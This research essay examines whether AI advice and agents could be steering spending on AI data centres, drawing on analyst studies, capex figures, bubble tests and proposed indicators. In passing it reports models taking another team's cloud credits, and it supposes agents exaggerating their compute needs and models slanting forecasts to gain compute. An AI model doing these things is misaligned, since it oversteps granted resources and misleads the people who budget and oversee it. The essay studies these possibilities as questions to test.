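Xue and colleagues studied analysts' reports after the data company FactSet added an AI assistant, at no extra cost, to a service that many analysts already had. After the assistant was added in December 2023, reports that cited FactSet drew on 26 per cent more sources and covered 24 per cent more topics, relative to other reports, and more of them appeared soon after earnings announcements. But their forecasts became less accurate on average, mainly when analysts covered complicated sets of companies, worked in small teams or had several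 forecasts to revise on the same day. A statistical model that received the same information did not get worse, so the information was probably sound and the analysts probably had too much of it to check. The researchers could see whether a report cited FactSet but not whether its author had used the assistant.

This seems to contradict the Italian study, in which forecasts got worse when analysts lost access to ChatGPT. Both results could be right if AI helps analysts who have time to check its output and hinders those who don't. Neither study measured whether AI made forecasts too optimistic, which matters more than accuracy for whether AI could steer investment.

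The closest evidence of a model's opinions reaching professional recommendations comes from a different subject, environmental, social and governance (ESG) investing, which favours companies with good records on matters such as pollution and the treatment of workers. In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Li and Yu (2026) gave ten models surveys that human investors had already taken. Private investors had expected ESG portfolios to earn 5.20 per cent a year and the whole market 7.13 per cent. The models' answers were 6.60 and 6.80 per cent, which implies almost no financial sacrifice in ESG investing. Their answers also differed far less from one another than people's did.

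Li and Yu then used detection software to find analysts who had started writing with AI. After adopting it, these analysts were more likely to recommend companies with high ESG scores, and they became more optimistic about those companies than other analysts were. They became slightly less optimistic about companies with low scores, so the change was not a general rise in optimism. A bias towards AI companies could also reach investors through analysts who use AI.

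But detection software makes mistakes. Li and Yu examined more than 36,000 reports, so if the software wrongly flagged one human-written report in 500, it would add about 70 false cases of AI use. Such mistakes would usually hide an effect rather than create one. A bigger problem is that the analysts chose when to start using AI, and some may have become more interested in ESG at the same time for other reasons.

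### Text that a model probably wrote

Companies' own publications also contain AI-written text. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated how much of 537,413 corporate press releases came from LLMs. Their method estimates the AI share of a whole collection without having to judge each document. In simplified form, it compares how often words appear:

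frequency in the collection = (1 − *α*) × frequency in human text + *α* × frequency in AI text

Here *α* is the share of AI text. Suppose a word appears in 1 per cent of sentences that people write and 5 per cent of sentences that models write. If it appears in 2 per cent of sentences in press releases, *α* is 25 per cent. The real method combines evidence from many words.

*AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead used GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, to classify individual posts on two investment websites. GPTZero's maker gave the researchers access to the software. It was right 98 per cent of the time in their own test on texts of known origin. The paper also cites a study of the documents that companies file before issuing new shares or bonds.

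| Kind of text | Date | Estimated AI share | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 23.8% | 2–3% even before ChatGPT |
| Press releases on PRNewswire | December 2023 | 16.4% | 2–3% even before ChatGPT |
| Articles on Seeking Alpha | late 2023, the peak | 13.7% | 2% wrong in a test |
| Posts on WallStreetBets | end of 2024 | 7.1% | 2% wrong in a test |
| Filings for new shares or bonds | 2024 | 2.5–4.5% | not comparable with the rows above |

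The shares for press releases are far above the error rate, so the rise is real even if the exact figures are wrong. For filings, an error of 2 percentage points would be nearly as large as the lowest estimate. All the figures stop at 2024, and they probably miss AI-generated text that people edited heavily. They also miss any use of AI that doesn't affect the wording. For example, an analyst who gets a demand forecast from a model and puts it in a report they wrote themselves would not be counted.

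*The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* found that AI-like text became more common in executives' prepared remarks on earnings calls after GPT-4 came out in early 2023, but not in their answers to questions. This suggests that the detectors were picking up AI drafting and not just a general change in how executives talk. The AI-like passages were more positive, less uncertain and more focused on the future. They were also more common at smaller, younger companies, which may be more hopeful to begin with.

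This could mislead anyone who measures corporate optimism by counting positive words, as Flynn and Sastry did with annual reports. If managers' views stay the same but they let a model polish their remarks, the measure will rise anyway. Investors who believe the remarks might then become more optimistic.

Simpler ways of spotting AI text are much less reliable. Liebergall (2026) reports that *Barron's* searched corporate documents for a sentence pattern that chatbots overuse and found it in 208 of them in 2025. One example came from the chief executive of the chip-design company Synopsys, writing about the engineering of AI. People used the pattern long before chatbots existed, so finding it in a particular document is little evidence that AI wrote the text.

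AI writing had different effects on the two websites. On Seeking Alpha, where editors review every article, positive AI-written articles preceded gains in the share price that did not reverse, so they seem to have contained useful information. On WallStreetBets, an open forum without such review, users posted AI-written text more often after private investors had been buying heavily, and the mood of an AI-written post predicted the mood of the comments under it. Higher volatility and sudden jumps in the share price tended to follow. Chatbots may have amplified enthusiasm that people already had, or excited investors may simply be more likely both to post AI-written text and to buy volatile shares.

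### Who decides on the spending

Boards and finance chiefs at a few large companies, along with the lenders behind the neoclouds, make the decisions that matter most for the buildout. A Controllers Council article on finance chiefs describes AI drafting text for financial reports and helping to collect the figures behind them. The chip maker ON Semiconductor has used AI to cut the time between closing its books and reporting its quarterly results from ten days to about eight. None of this work determines how many factories or data centres a company builds.

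Advice on corporate reporting makes the same distinction. The British reporting consultancy Falcon Windsor conducted research among large listed companies and investors as part of its *AI campaign*. It planned the research with Imperial College London and carried it out with the technology company Insig AI. Falcon Windsor and Insig AI both have a commercial interest in how companies use AI. The news site DIGIT describes a report on the same theme, in which companies and investors agreed that corporate reports must express management's own opinion. The report recommends treating AI like "a precocious intern" that works quickly but needs supervision. Companies may not follow such recommendations in practice.

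Using AI to draft documents can also be hard to separate from using it to make decisions. Suppose a finance team asks an LLM to summarize a 200-page data hall proposal in two pages for the board. The model puts the growth forecast in the first paragraph and leaves out a warning about the local electricity supply. The directors could still honestly tell a survey that AI hadn't helped them decide. Another company might run its forecast through a model after approving the project and truthfully report that it uses AI in investment decisions, although the model's output changed nothing.

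Counting the companies that use AI for planning would reveal little about whether AI is steering their investments. An executive's remark about consulting ChatGPT would establish only that the conversation took place. To show that a chatbot had influenced an investment, an investigator would need at least the question, the answer and a record of the plan before and after. Even if the plan grew after the conversation, it might also have grown after neutral advice, so the investigator would need to know what a neutral model would have answered.

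The evidence on investors comes closer to meeting this standard than the evidence on companies, because outages and the Italian ban cut off access to ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to the market. These interruptions show that AI tools changed how much people traded and how analysts worked, but not that the changes favoured AI companies or affected construction.

### When AI systems use the compute themselves

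Cloud companies record agents' compute use as ordinary customer revenue, so it looks like sound demand, and much of it may be.

Suppose that a company's agents use $1,000 of compute in a day and finish work that would have cost $8,000 in staff time. The company is $7,000 better off, and nobody has misled it. Now suppose that a more economical agent would have produced the same results for $700. The extra $300 comes from the agents' habits, and it counts as steering if those habits reflect a tendency to favor using more compute, even though the company still gains. The bill is $1,000 whether $300 of it was avoidable or none was, so only a test of different agents on the same tasks could tell the two cases apart.

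Customers have a reason to look for agents that waste less compute, since they pay for the waste. This pressure may be weaker inside an AI developer, whose researchers use the company's own models. But a high dollar value of AI use per researcher would be weak evidence of waste, because it will overstate what the chips and electricity cost if the developer values that use at the prices it charges customers. A large share of research work led by AI would also be weak evidence, because a company would delegate work to good agents whether or not they wasted compute.

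A person usually sets a budget for agents that can rent servers. The budget limits their spending, except in cases like those in *Instrumental Choices*, where some models took another team's cloud credits. An agent could still influence the budget by telling its manager that it needs more compute to finish the job. An increase pays for useful work if the agent is right, but if the agent habitually exaggerates what it needs, the extra spending results from biased advice, as it would if a chatbot had given a board an inflated forecast.

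## What the investment data show

Companies seldom reveal what a chatbot told them about a planned data hall, but they have to report what they spend. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), a collection of public data from the Federal Reserve, lists large technology companies' quarterly purchases of property and equipment. Its table compares the combined purchases of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft with private spending on data-centre construction in the United States.

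| Year | Capex of the four companies | Change from the year before | US data-centre construction in December, annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $128 billion | +34% | $11 billion |
| 2022 | $151 billion | +18% | $14 billion |
| 2023 | $147 billion | −3% | $24 billion |
| 2024 | $228 billion | +55% | $45 billion |
| 2025 | $376 billion | +65% | $55 billion |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (forecast) | not comparable | $59 billion (May) |

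The 2026 forecast comes from Fitzgerald, who also counts equipment that companies acquire through finance leases. Including that equipment would raise the table's 2024 figure by about a tenth. In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

Most of the recent growth has been in computing equipment. Between March 2025 and March 2026, American spending on data-centre buildings rose by 25 per cent, while business investment in computers and related equipment rose by 72 per cent. Smaller builders have also expanded quickly. Oracle and the AI cloud company CoreWeave together spent $7 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and $26 billion a year later.

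### The buildout's share of the economy

The economist Jason Furman estimates that data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them now take about 2.5 per cent of American GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. Furman writes in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that this is already more than the telecom and fibre buildout took. It is still far below the 7.3 per cent Britain spent on railways in 1847. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) suggests that AI data centres could require 3.6 per cent of GDP a year through 2032.

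Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the American economy would have developed without the boom. The simulation took spending on data centres and their equipment above its 2015–2022 trend, which began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 per cent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. About three quarters of this went on imports, which add nothing to American output:

spending on American production = 1.3% × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3% of GDP

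In the simulation, the buildout raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent. The stock market boom that came with it made people richer and more willing to spend, and the two together raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent. If both ended, growth would be about 0.5 percentage points lower in the next year and 0.25 points lower in the year after, which would not be a recession.

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who wrote the Brookings paper, described a much larger effect to Columbia Business School: "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers." The treatment of imports probably explains much of the difference. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), economists at the Bank of Italy, also found that AI investment greatly boosted demand but contributed less to GDP growth after they subtracted imports. In the latest official figures, which Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive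 AI Investment*, computer investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, while a surge in imports of chips and similar goods held back economic growth.

Furman's result is only one model's estimate, but it suggests that AI steering would be hard to detect in national statistics. If steering accounted for a tenth of the above-trend spending, it would have raised GDP by about 0.03 per cent, far less than the usual revisions to the figures. Furman used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, to work with the model behind this fairly modest estimate of AI's importance.

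### Cash, debt and leases

The hyperscalers used to pay for construction from their own earnings. According to Fitzgerald's figures, the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capex, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that in the latest quarter Amazon brought in $42.4 billion from operations and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, leaving a gap of about $35 billion.

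*AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, dates the change earlier, to the third quarter of 2025. It says the largest technology companies then spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations for the first time. That is hard to reconcile with $209 billion of free cash flow, unless the post compares capital investment with profits, which are lower than cash flow because they are measured after depreciation.

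Estimates of the borrowing also depend on what they include. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports both the $599 billion estimate and a Federal Reserve measure of more than $680 billion. Even the higher figure leaves out some private deals with lenders. Moltzen puts that figure at about five times the 2023 total.

The Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion in leases and guarantees that do not appear as debt on the companies' balance sheets. Alphabet alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that have not yet started. Meta will invest 20 per cent of the expected $41 billion cost of its data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas. Other investors will supply the remaining $32.8 billion, and Meta will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Meta's capex may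 therefore include only a small part of the construction it has caused.

The debt looks less alarming when compared with the companies' earnings. 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, reports that hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation have risen by $323 billion. But this measure of earnings excludes the cost of replacing worn-out or obsolete chips, one of the largest costs of running an AI data centre.

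### When a supplier funds its customer

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer or lends to it, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. For example, Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. That is $10 billion per gigawatt. Suppose the systems for one gigawatt cost $35 billion. The money would then move as follows:

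1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion and receives shares in return.
2. OpenAI raises another $25 billion from customers, lenders or other investors.
3. OpenAI pays Nvidia $35 billion for the systems.
4. Nvidia reports $35 billion of sales, although only $25 billion of the money came from anyone else.

Treating Nvidia's sales as a measure of outside demand would overestimate that demand by 40 per cent. The chips still exist and may well earn back what they cost. But if OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose a large customer and the value of its OpenAI shares at the same time. The announcement was a letter of intent, so this example shows how such a deal works, not what Nvidia has paid.

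Circular deals are not evidence of AI steering, because equipment makers also lent to their customers during the telecom boom. But these deals make sales figures less reliable evidence that the buildout is a sound response to demand.

### Revenue, capacity and depreciation

AI revenue is harder to measure than AI spending because cloud companies sell AI together with other services. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of the company's ordinary cloud services, which makes it unclear how much of that revenue to credit to AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that companies that produce AI models have grown extremely fast and account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. An investor quoted in an undated article by The Daily Upside is more pessimistic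 and claims that depreciation is "literally twice" revenue and that revenue must grow roughly tenfold to cover it. If depreciation is twice revenue, revenue only has to double to cover it, so the tenfold figure is consistent only if depreciation also grows about fivefold.

Alphabet spends about 65 per cent of its technical investment on servers and networking equipment and the rest on data centres, which it expects to last between seven and 40 years. Suppose the four companies spend $730 billion this year, divided in the same way, and that servers last the six years Alphabet assumes and buildings last 20:

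yearly depreciation = $475 billion / 6 + $255 billion / 20 ≈ $92 billion

If the servers last only three years, the yearly cost of the equipment and buildings bought in 2026 alone rises to $171 billion, excluding electricity, staff and interest.

Newer chips tend to lower the value of older ones. In the Federal Reserve's data, Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost about $25 for each trillion operations per second, while the B200, released in early 2025, cost about $15. If chips were plentiful, the rent on an H100 would have to fall by about 40 per cent to compete with the B200, even without counting electricity. But the B300, released six months after the B200, cost more, at about $17.

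Owners can still charge high rents for old chips while computing capacity is scarce, and several signs suggest that it is. *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, describes customers queuing for cloud capacity and order books that reach into 2028. South Korean export prices for DRAM memory chips rose by 21 per cent between December 2025 and May 2026. In October, Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it wanted less.

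### The strains of autumn 2026

Lenders became more cautious in the autumn but kept lending. MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) reports that the volume of AI debt had unsettled the bond market and that borrowers had to offer higher interest rates to sell it all. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Reuters report, adds that banks tightened their terms even for projects with a hyperscaler's guarantee, and that neoclouds shelved some bond sales. It links this to a fall in technology shares and to voters' opposition to data centres in the November elections. Yet four companies raised $50 billion plus €15 billion between 29 October and 5 November, according to Moltzen.

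The hyperscalers' combined spending forecast for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $745 billion in July. It barely changed in October, when only the upper end fell, by $5 billion. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet also expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could spend a combined $1 trillion that year.

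This difference is easy to explain without AI influence. A lender earns only fixed interest even if a data centre makes a fortune, but can lose the whole loan if the data centre fails, so lenders worry more than shareholders about overbuilding. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, had already noted in January that share prices reflected far more optimism than debt prices. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) argues that credit may determine the pace of the buildout. Brill manages bonds, and this view makes that market especially important, but it is plausible for neoclouds, which have little cash of their own.

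Lenders' caution is weak evidence against one kind of steering, in which chatbots make all their users much more hopeful about AI. Banks and bond investors can use the same chatbots as everyone else, so such steering should have made them more hopeful too. A smaller bias, or one that mainly affected the companies that build data centres, could still exist.

### Testing share prices for explosive growth

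Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed the most widely used statistical test for bubbles, known as the PSY test. It checks whether a price grows faster as it gets higher. Wang and Chen give the basic equation, which in simplified form is:

change in price = *α* + *β* × previous price + effect of recent changes + chance

If *β* is zero, the current price does not affect the next change in price. If *β* is above zero, the price tends to accelerate. For example, if *β* is 0.02 per month and the other terms are zero, a share at $100 would rise by $2 in the next month, while a share at $200 would rise by $4.

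A bubble may last only a small part of the period under study, so the test estimates *β* over many stretches with different start and end dates and takes the one with the strongest evidence that *β* is positive. Someone who searches enough stretches will find one that looks explosive by luck, so researchers run the same search on simulated prices that move at random. They report explosive growth only if the real price gives a stronger result than, say, 95 per cent of the simulated ones.

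Tests of this kind give conflicting results for AI shares. In *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (2025), Basele, Phillips and Shi studied the market and seven large technology companies. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues ran the PSY test on the same companies before and after removing the part of the price that technological progress might justify. In *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026), Sarkar and Wells designed a test that is less likely to give a false result when volatility changes suddenly.

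| Share or index | Basele and colleagues, December 2022 to January 2025 | Chen and colleagues, standard test | Chen and colleagues, adjusted test | Sarkar and Wells, 2022 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market or Nasdaq index | Explosive | Not in the AI years | No | No |
| Nvidia | Explosive | Explosive | No | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| Alphabet | Explosive | Explosive | No | From October 2025 |
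| Microsoft | Explosive | Explosive | No | No |
| Amazon | Explosive | No | No | No |
| Meta | Explosive | No | No | Briefly |
| Tesla | Explosive | Explosive | Explosive | No |
| Apple | No | No | Explosive | No |

Sarkar and Wells also found explosive growth in the chip makers TSMC and Micron that was still under way in early 2026. They set the threshold so that a share without a bubble would cross it about 10 per cent of the time. With 12 companies in the study, one or two false alarms would be unsurprising, though the episodes at Micron and Nvidia look stronger than false alarms.

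The standard test can mistake a young technology's fast-growing fundamentals for a bubble. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of a technology boom with no bubble, the test gave a false positive in at least 93 per cent of cases, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

To correct for this, Chen and colleagues used data from 2006 to 2019 to estimate how the Nasdaq index moves with productivity, patents and investment in information technology. They then predicted the index for 2020 to 2025 and tested the gap between the prediction and the actual index for explosive growth. They found none, and the index was on average about 17 per cent below the prediction.

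But investment in information technology includes some of the compute buildout. If excessive optimism led companies to buy too many servers, the method would count those purchases as a reason for higher share prices. Chen and colleagues accept that such feedback could hide part of a bubble, so their result weakens the evidence for a bubble but does not rule one out. They got the same result when they left out information technology investment, which makes this problem less serious.

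None of these tests could show whether AI systems helped cause a bubble, because the only information they use about investors is the price. The dates of an explosive episode can only loosely suggest a cause. Sarkar and Wells point out that Nvidia's episode began after surprisingly good results in November 2023 and ended after analysts became less eager to raise their forecasts. This timing fits a response to earnings better than a response to a new chatbot, but earnings reports and model releases are so frequent that almost any date will be close to one of each.

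### Why companies might build ahead of revenue

Sequoia Capital describes a race between cloud companies. Scarcity speeds it up, because if one company does not secure land, electricity and builders, a rival may get them first. Smaller companies may feel even more pressure, since there could be nothing left for them to buy. The table shows how such a race between two companies might work, using invented figures for one company's profit in billions of dollars.

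| | Its rival builds moderately | Its rival builds heavily |
|---|---|---|
| The company builds moderately | 10 | 3 |
| The company builds heavily | 8 | 6 |

If both build moderately, each earns $10 billion and neither gains by changing its plan. If one starts to build heavily, the other earns $6 billion by matching it but only $3 billion by holding back. Once both build heavily, each earns less than before, and neither gains by cutting back alone.

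The race can explain why spending grows so large, but something else has to start it. In this example, a company that is building moderately loses $2 billion if it expands first, so it must expect a better return from expansion than the table shows. That expectation might come from real news about demand, an executive's overconfidence or a slanted forecast from an LLM. A small amount of AI steering at one company could therefore lead rivals that had never consulted a chatbot to build more. A small human mistake could have the same effect, so the size of the response is weak evidence of what caused it.

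Rivalry between states adds to the pressure to build. Governments that see compute as a source of military and economic power have reasons to welcome or subsidise data centres that might never repay private investors. Chatbots cannot have created this rivalry, although officials now use them too, because the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

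Executives may also simply believe in AI. Jassy called it a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and predicted that Amazon's cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent a year in 2027 and 2028. This confidence does not seem to depend on the most dramatic claims about AI. Fitzgerald counted mentions of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in the companies' latest results and found none from Amazon or Alphabet. However, executives may hold stronger beliefs than they tell investors, and their public optimism also helps them defend their spending.

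### The case that demand justifies the spending

The spending may instead be a reasonable response to a technology that is improving very quickly. The Federal Reserve's data include estimates of the longest software tasks that a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. The limit rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A company that planned its data centres around what models could do in 2023 would have badly underestimated what customers might want three years later.

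The share of American businesses with at least 250 employees that use AI also rose, from 30 per cent at the end of 2025 to 38 per cent in June 2026. Carollo and colleagues attribute the investment to current and expected demand for AI services. A data centre takes years to plan and build, so a company that waited for the revenue before building would be unable to meet the demand. Meta, for example, says its Muse models need a lot of compute now but expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

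Technology shares are also less expensive relative to earnings than at the height of the internet boom. The Daily Upside reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, traded at 60 times expected yearly earnings in 2000 and 32 times when the article appeared. The main companies building compute were highly profitable before the current boom began, whereas many of the fibre companies in the internet boom had few customers.

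*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates how much economic growth could be consistent with the investment. Its scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030, with AI making up between 8 and 39 per cent of the economy. The range is so wide that heavy spending could be sensible even if the best outcomes are unlikely. But the method uses investment as evidence of future growth, so if biased advice had raised investment, it would also have raised the growth estimates.

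The demand is also uncertain. Carollo and colleagues find that most companies still use AI little or not at all and that its effect on productivity so far appears small. A full order book shows that customers want compute at today's prices, but some of those customers are AI developers that pay with investors' money. If investors became less hopeful and cut their funding, part of the demand would disappear.

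### Which came first?

AI advice cannot have caused spending that companies decided on before anyone relied on that advice. The table compares spending over time with the evidence on investors' use of AI.

| Period | Spending | Reliance on AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | The four companies' yearly capex rises from $69 billion to $151 billion | ChatGPT appears only in the last month |
| First half of 2023 | Their quarterly capex falls to about $34 billion, from $39 billion in late 2022 | Trading already drops when ChatGPT fails |
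| Late 2023 | Quarterly capex reaches $43 billion, a new record | Over 40 per cent of hedge funds seem to use generative AI |
| 2024 | Quarterly capex rises to $72 billion, and Furman's above-trend spending begins | Nearly 60 per cent of hedge funds seem to use it |
| 2025 to early 2026 | Quarterly capex rises to $130 billion | Use continues to spread |

American data-centre construction rose by half between January 2021 and November 2022. Chatbot advice came too late to cause the growth before 2023. It is also an unlikely cause of much of the construction in 2023, because companies plan data centres long before they start paying builders.

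Most of the acceleration came later, when AI advice was already available. Microsoft moved first, raising its quarterly capex by 50 per cent between the first and third quarters of 2023. As an investor in OpenAI and a seller of OpenAI's models, it had unusually good information about demand and little need for AI advice to see that AI was promising. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta increased their spending strongly only in late 2023 or 2024. That timing is as consistent with a race between the companies as with the spread of AI advice.

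The timing is therefore compatible with AI steering but is only weak evidence for it. Better models led more people to ask them for advice and also gave companies more reason to build, so use and investment would have risen together even if the advice had been neutral. The evidence on use also comes mainly from investors and analysts. No comparable record shows whether or when hyperscalers' boards began to consult LLMs about capex.

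Comparing recent spending with the earlier trend doesn't give a clear answer either. Between 2019 and 2022, the four companies' capex grew by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, it would have reached $331 billion in 2025, only $45 billion less than the real figure. But Amazon's spending in those years included a huge pandemic expansion of its warehouses. The same calculation for the other three companies gives $147 billion for 2025, but they spent $244 billion, a difference of $97 billion. Real demand, rivalry, executives' enthusiasm and AI steering could each account for part of that difference.

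## Possible indicators and how much each could show

The table lists eight proposed indicators that might help distinguish AI steering from a speculative boom or a sound response to demand. They build on existing research, but nobody has shown that any of them can detect AI steering.

| What to measure | Who holds the data | In a speculative boom | In a sound response to demand | With AI steering | Main confounder |
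|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment plans before and after a model changes or becomes unavailable | Companies, AI providers | No shift | No shift | Plans follow the model's lean | The new model may also be more useful |
| AI spending by companies that rely heavily on AI advice, compared with others of the same industry and size | Companies, AI providers | Higher, as enthusiasts use more AI | Higher, if AI suits these companies | Higher | Believers in AI use more AI |
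| Errors or unusual assumptions that recur in unrelated business cases and in models' answers | Companies, lenders, auditors | Common, with a human origin | Rare | Common, with a model as the origin | Models learned many errors from people |
| Plans that companies approve after AI analysis but independent human reviewers reject | Companies | Equally common without AI analysis | Rare | More common with AI analysis, above all for compute | Reviewers may be wrong or use AI themselves |
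| Models' ratings of compute projects and matched non-AI projects | Anyone with access to the models | No prediction | No prediction | Higher for compute | The projects may not really be equal |
| Spending after human enthusiasm and expected returns fall | Companies, survey firms | Falls after a delay | Falls | Continues where models still forecast growth | Contracts and half-finished buildings |
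| Compute that agents use per finished task | Cloud companies, AI developers | No prediction | Steady or falling | Rises without better results | Tasks may get harder |
| Models' demand forecasts when the answer can and cannot affect the supply of compute | AI developers, outside testers | No difference | No difference | Higher when it can, if the system pursues compute | Flattery of a hopeful user |

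The table leaves out how quickly enthusiasm spreads, because a common source that grows stronger can look like contagion in the Bass model. It also leaves out a widening gap between enthusiasts and sceptics. Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together, so AI influence is more likely to make companies' plans alike than to move them apart, though rivalry would also make them alike.

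### What the indicators could show

Comparing models' ratings of matched projects is the cheapest test, and it could follow the title swap used by Trabelsi and colleagues. They paired both job titles with both sets of job details, so real differences between the jobs could not explain the result. An auditor could describe two buildings with the same cost, risk and expected income, and call each one a data hall in one test and a refrigerated warehouse in another. If a model predicted an 11 per cent return for both buildings when they were called data halls and 10 per cent when they were called warehouses, the label would be the cause of the difference.

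Experiments have already measured a pro-AI bias, so finding that some widely used models favour compute projects would not be very surprising, and it would show nothing about spending. Finding that none do could be more informative, because it would make biased advice an unlikely cause of the buildout.

If companies that rely on AI advice spend more on AI, that would be weak evidence of AI influence, because a board that believes in AI will probably both consult chatbots and buy computing capacity. Matching companies by industry and size does not remove this problem. Researchers could also use old annual reports to match companies by their enthusiasm for AI before ChatGPT appeared, but some boards will have changed their minds since then.

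Reliance on advice is also hard to measure from outside. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates how much AI-written text appears in press releases and LinkedIn job postings, but a company can use AI to write job postings without asking it where to invest. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* infers companies' exposure to AI from how their share prices move with AI use. General exposure to AI use predicted faster capex growth, while exposure to agents had no significant link with investment after controlling for general exposure. Neither kind of exposure measures whether a company follows a model's advice.

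The rate at which reviewers reject approved plans would be informative only with the right comparisons. Suppose reviewers who don't use AI reject 30 per cent of the compute projects that a company approved after AI analysis, and 20 per cent of those it approved without it. If they reject 20 per cent of warehouse projects with or without AI analysis, the extra 10 percentage points are specific to AI analysis of compute projects. A 30 per cent rejection rate alone could just mean that the reviewers are cautious.

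An experiment by Jacqueline Lane and co-authors, described by Harvard Business School, shows that such a review is practical. They had 72 experts and 156 other people screen 48 entries in a global health competition under three conditions, with GPT-4 recommending whether each entry should pass. Companies could similarly give reviewers the same proposals with and without a model's recommendation.

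Continued spending after enthusiasm fades is probably the weakest indicator in the table, because it can happen without AI influence. Railway construction more than tripled while share prices were falling in the 1840s, and hyperscalers have signed long purchase commitments that they can't easily cancel. New data halls approved after a company's own expected returns have fallen would be more informative than total spending, which includes the cost of finishing old projects.

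An agent's compute use per task is easy to misread because the mix of tasks is changing. According to *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, a request for an agent task on the AI routing service OpenRouter used about 48,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), compared with about 9,500 for a request that involved neither agents nor coding. Responses in which the model called an outside tool, such as a database, rose from 8.5 per cent of tokens in September 2025 to 76.8 per cent a year later. This shift would have raised compute per request even if agents had wasted no compute.

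### When many plans contain the same mistake

Companies with little in common may make the same mistake if they consult the same model. Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got Trendslop in Return*, reports that across thousands of simulations, leading models almost always chose the same fashionable strategies, whatever the company's circumstances. If a shipping company and a hospital both justified an AI project with the same argument, and the argument suited neither of them, it might have come from a model, but it might also have come from a fashionable consultant.

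*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) seems to be the closest existing test of whether people pick up models' errors. It used questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The figure for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

Spiro then took 179 questions that had been open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, and estimated how far the crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models':

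change in forecast = constant + 0.061 × (outcome − old forecast) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − old forecast)

The outcome term, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, allows for people learning more about the event as time passes. If the models' forecast was 20 percentage points above the crowd's, the last term would raise the crowd's forecast by about half a point. The margin of error runs from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 1.5, so the models may have had no influence.

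The test was too small to rule out a modest influence. Spiro calculates that the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and suggests that about 500 questions would be enough. But the study's margin of error implies that about 1,300 questions would be needed for the usual 80 per cent chance. The test also used the first forecast after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and few forecasters could have come to depend on it. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them, whereas a tired finance team might have more.

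Spiro's most useful finding for business cases is that, before ChatGPT appeared, the crowd's errors already followed nearly the same pattern across five topics as the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. Five topics are very few, but the result fits the idea that models learned these mistakes from people. An overoptimistic forecast that appears in both a business case and a chatbot's answer may therefore come from the same newspapers.

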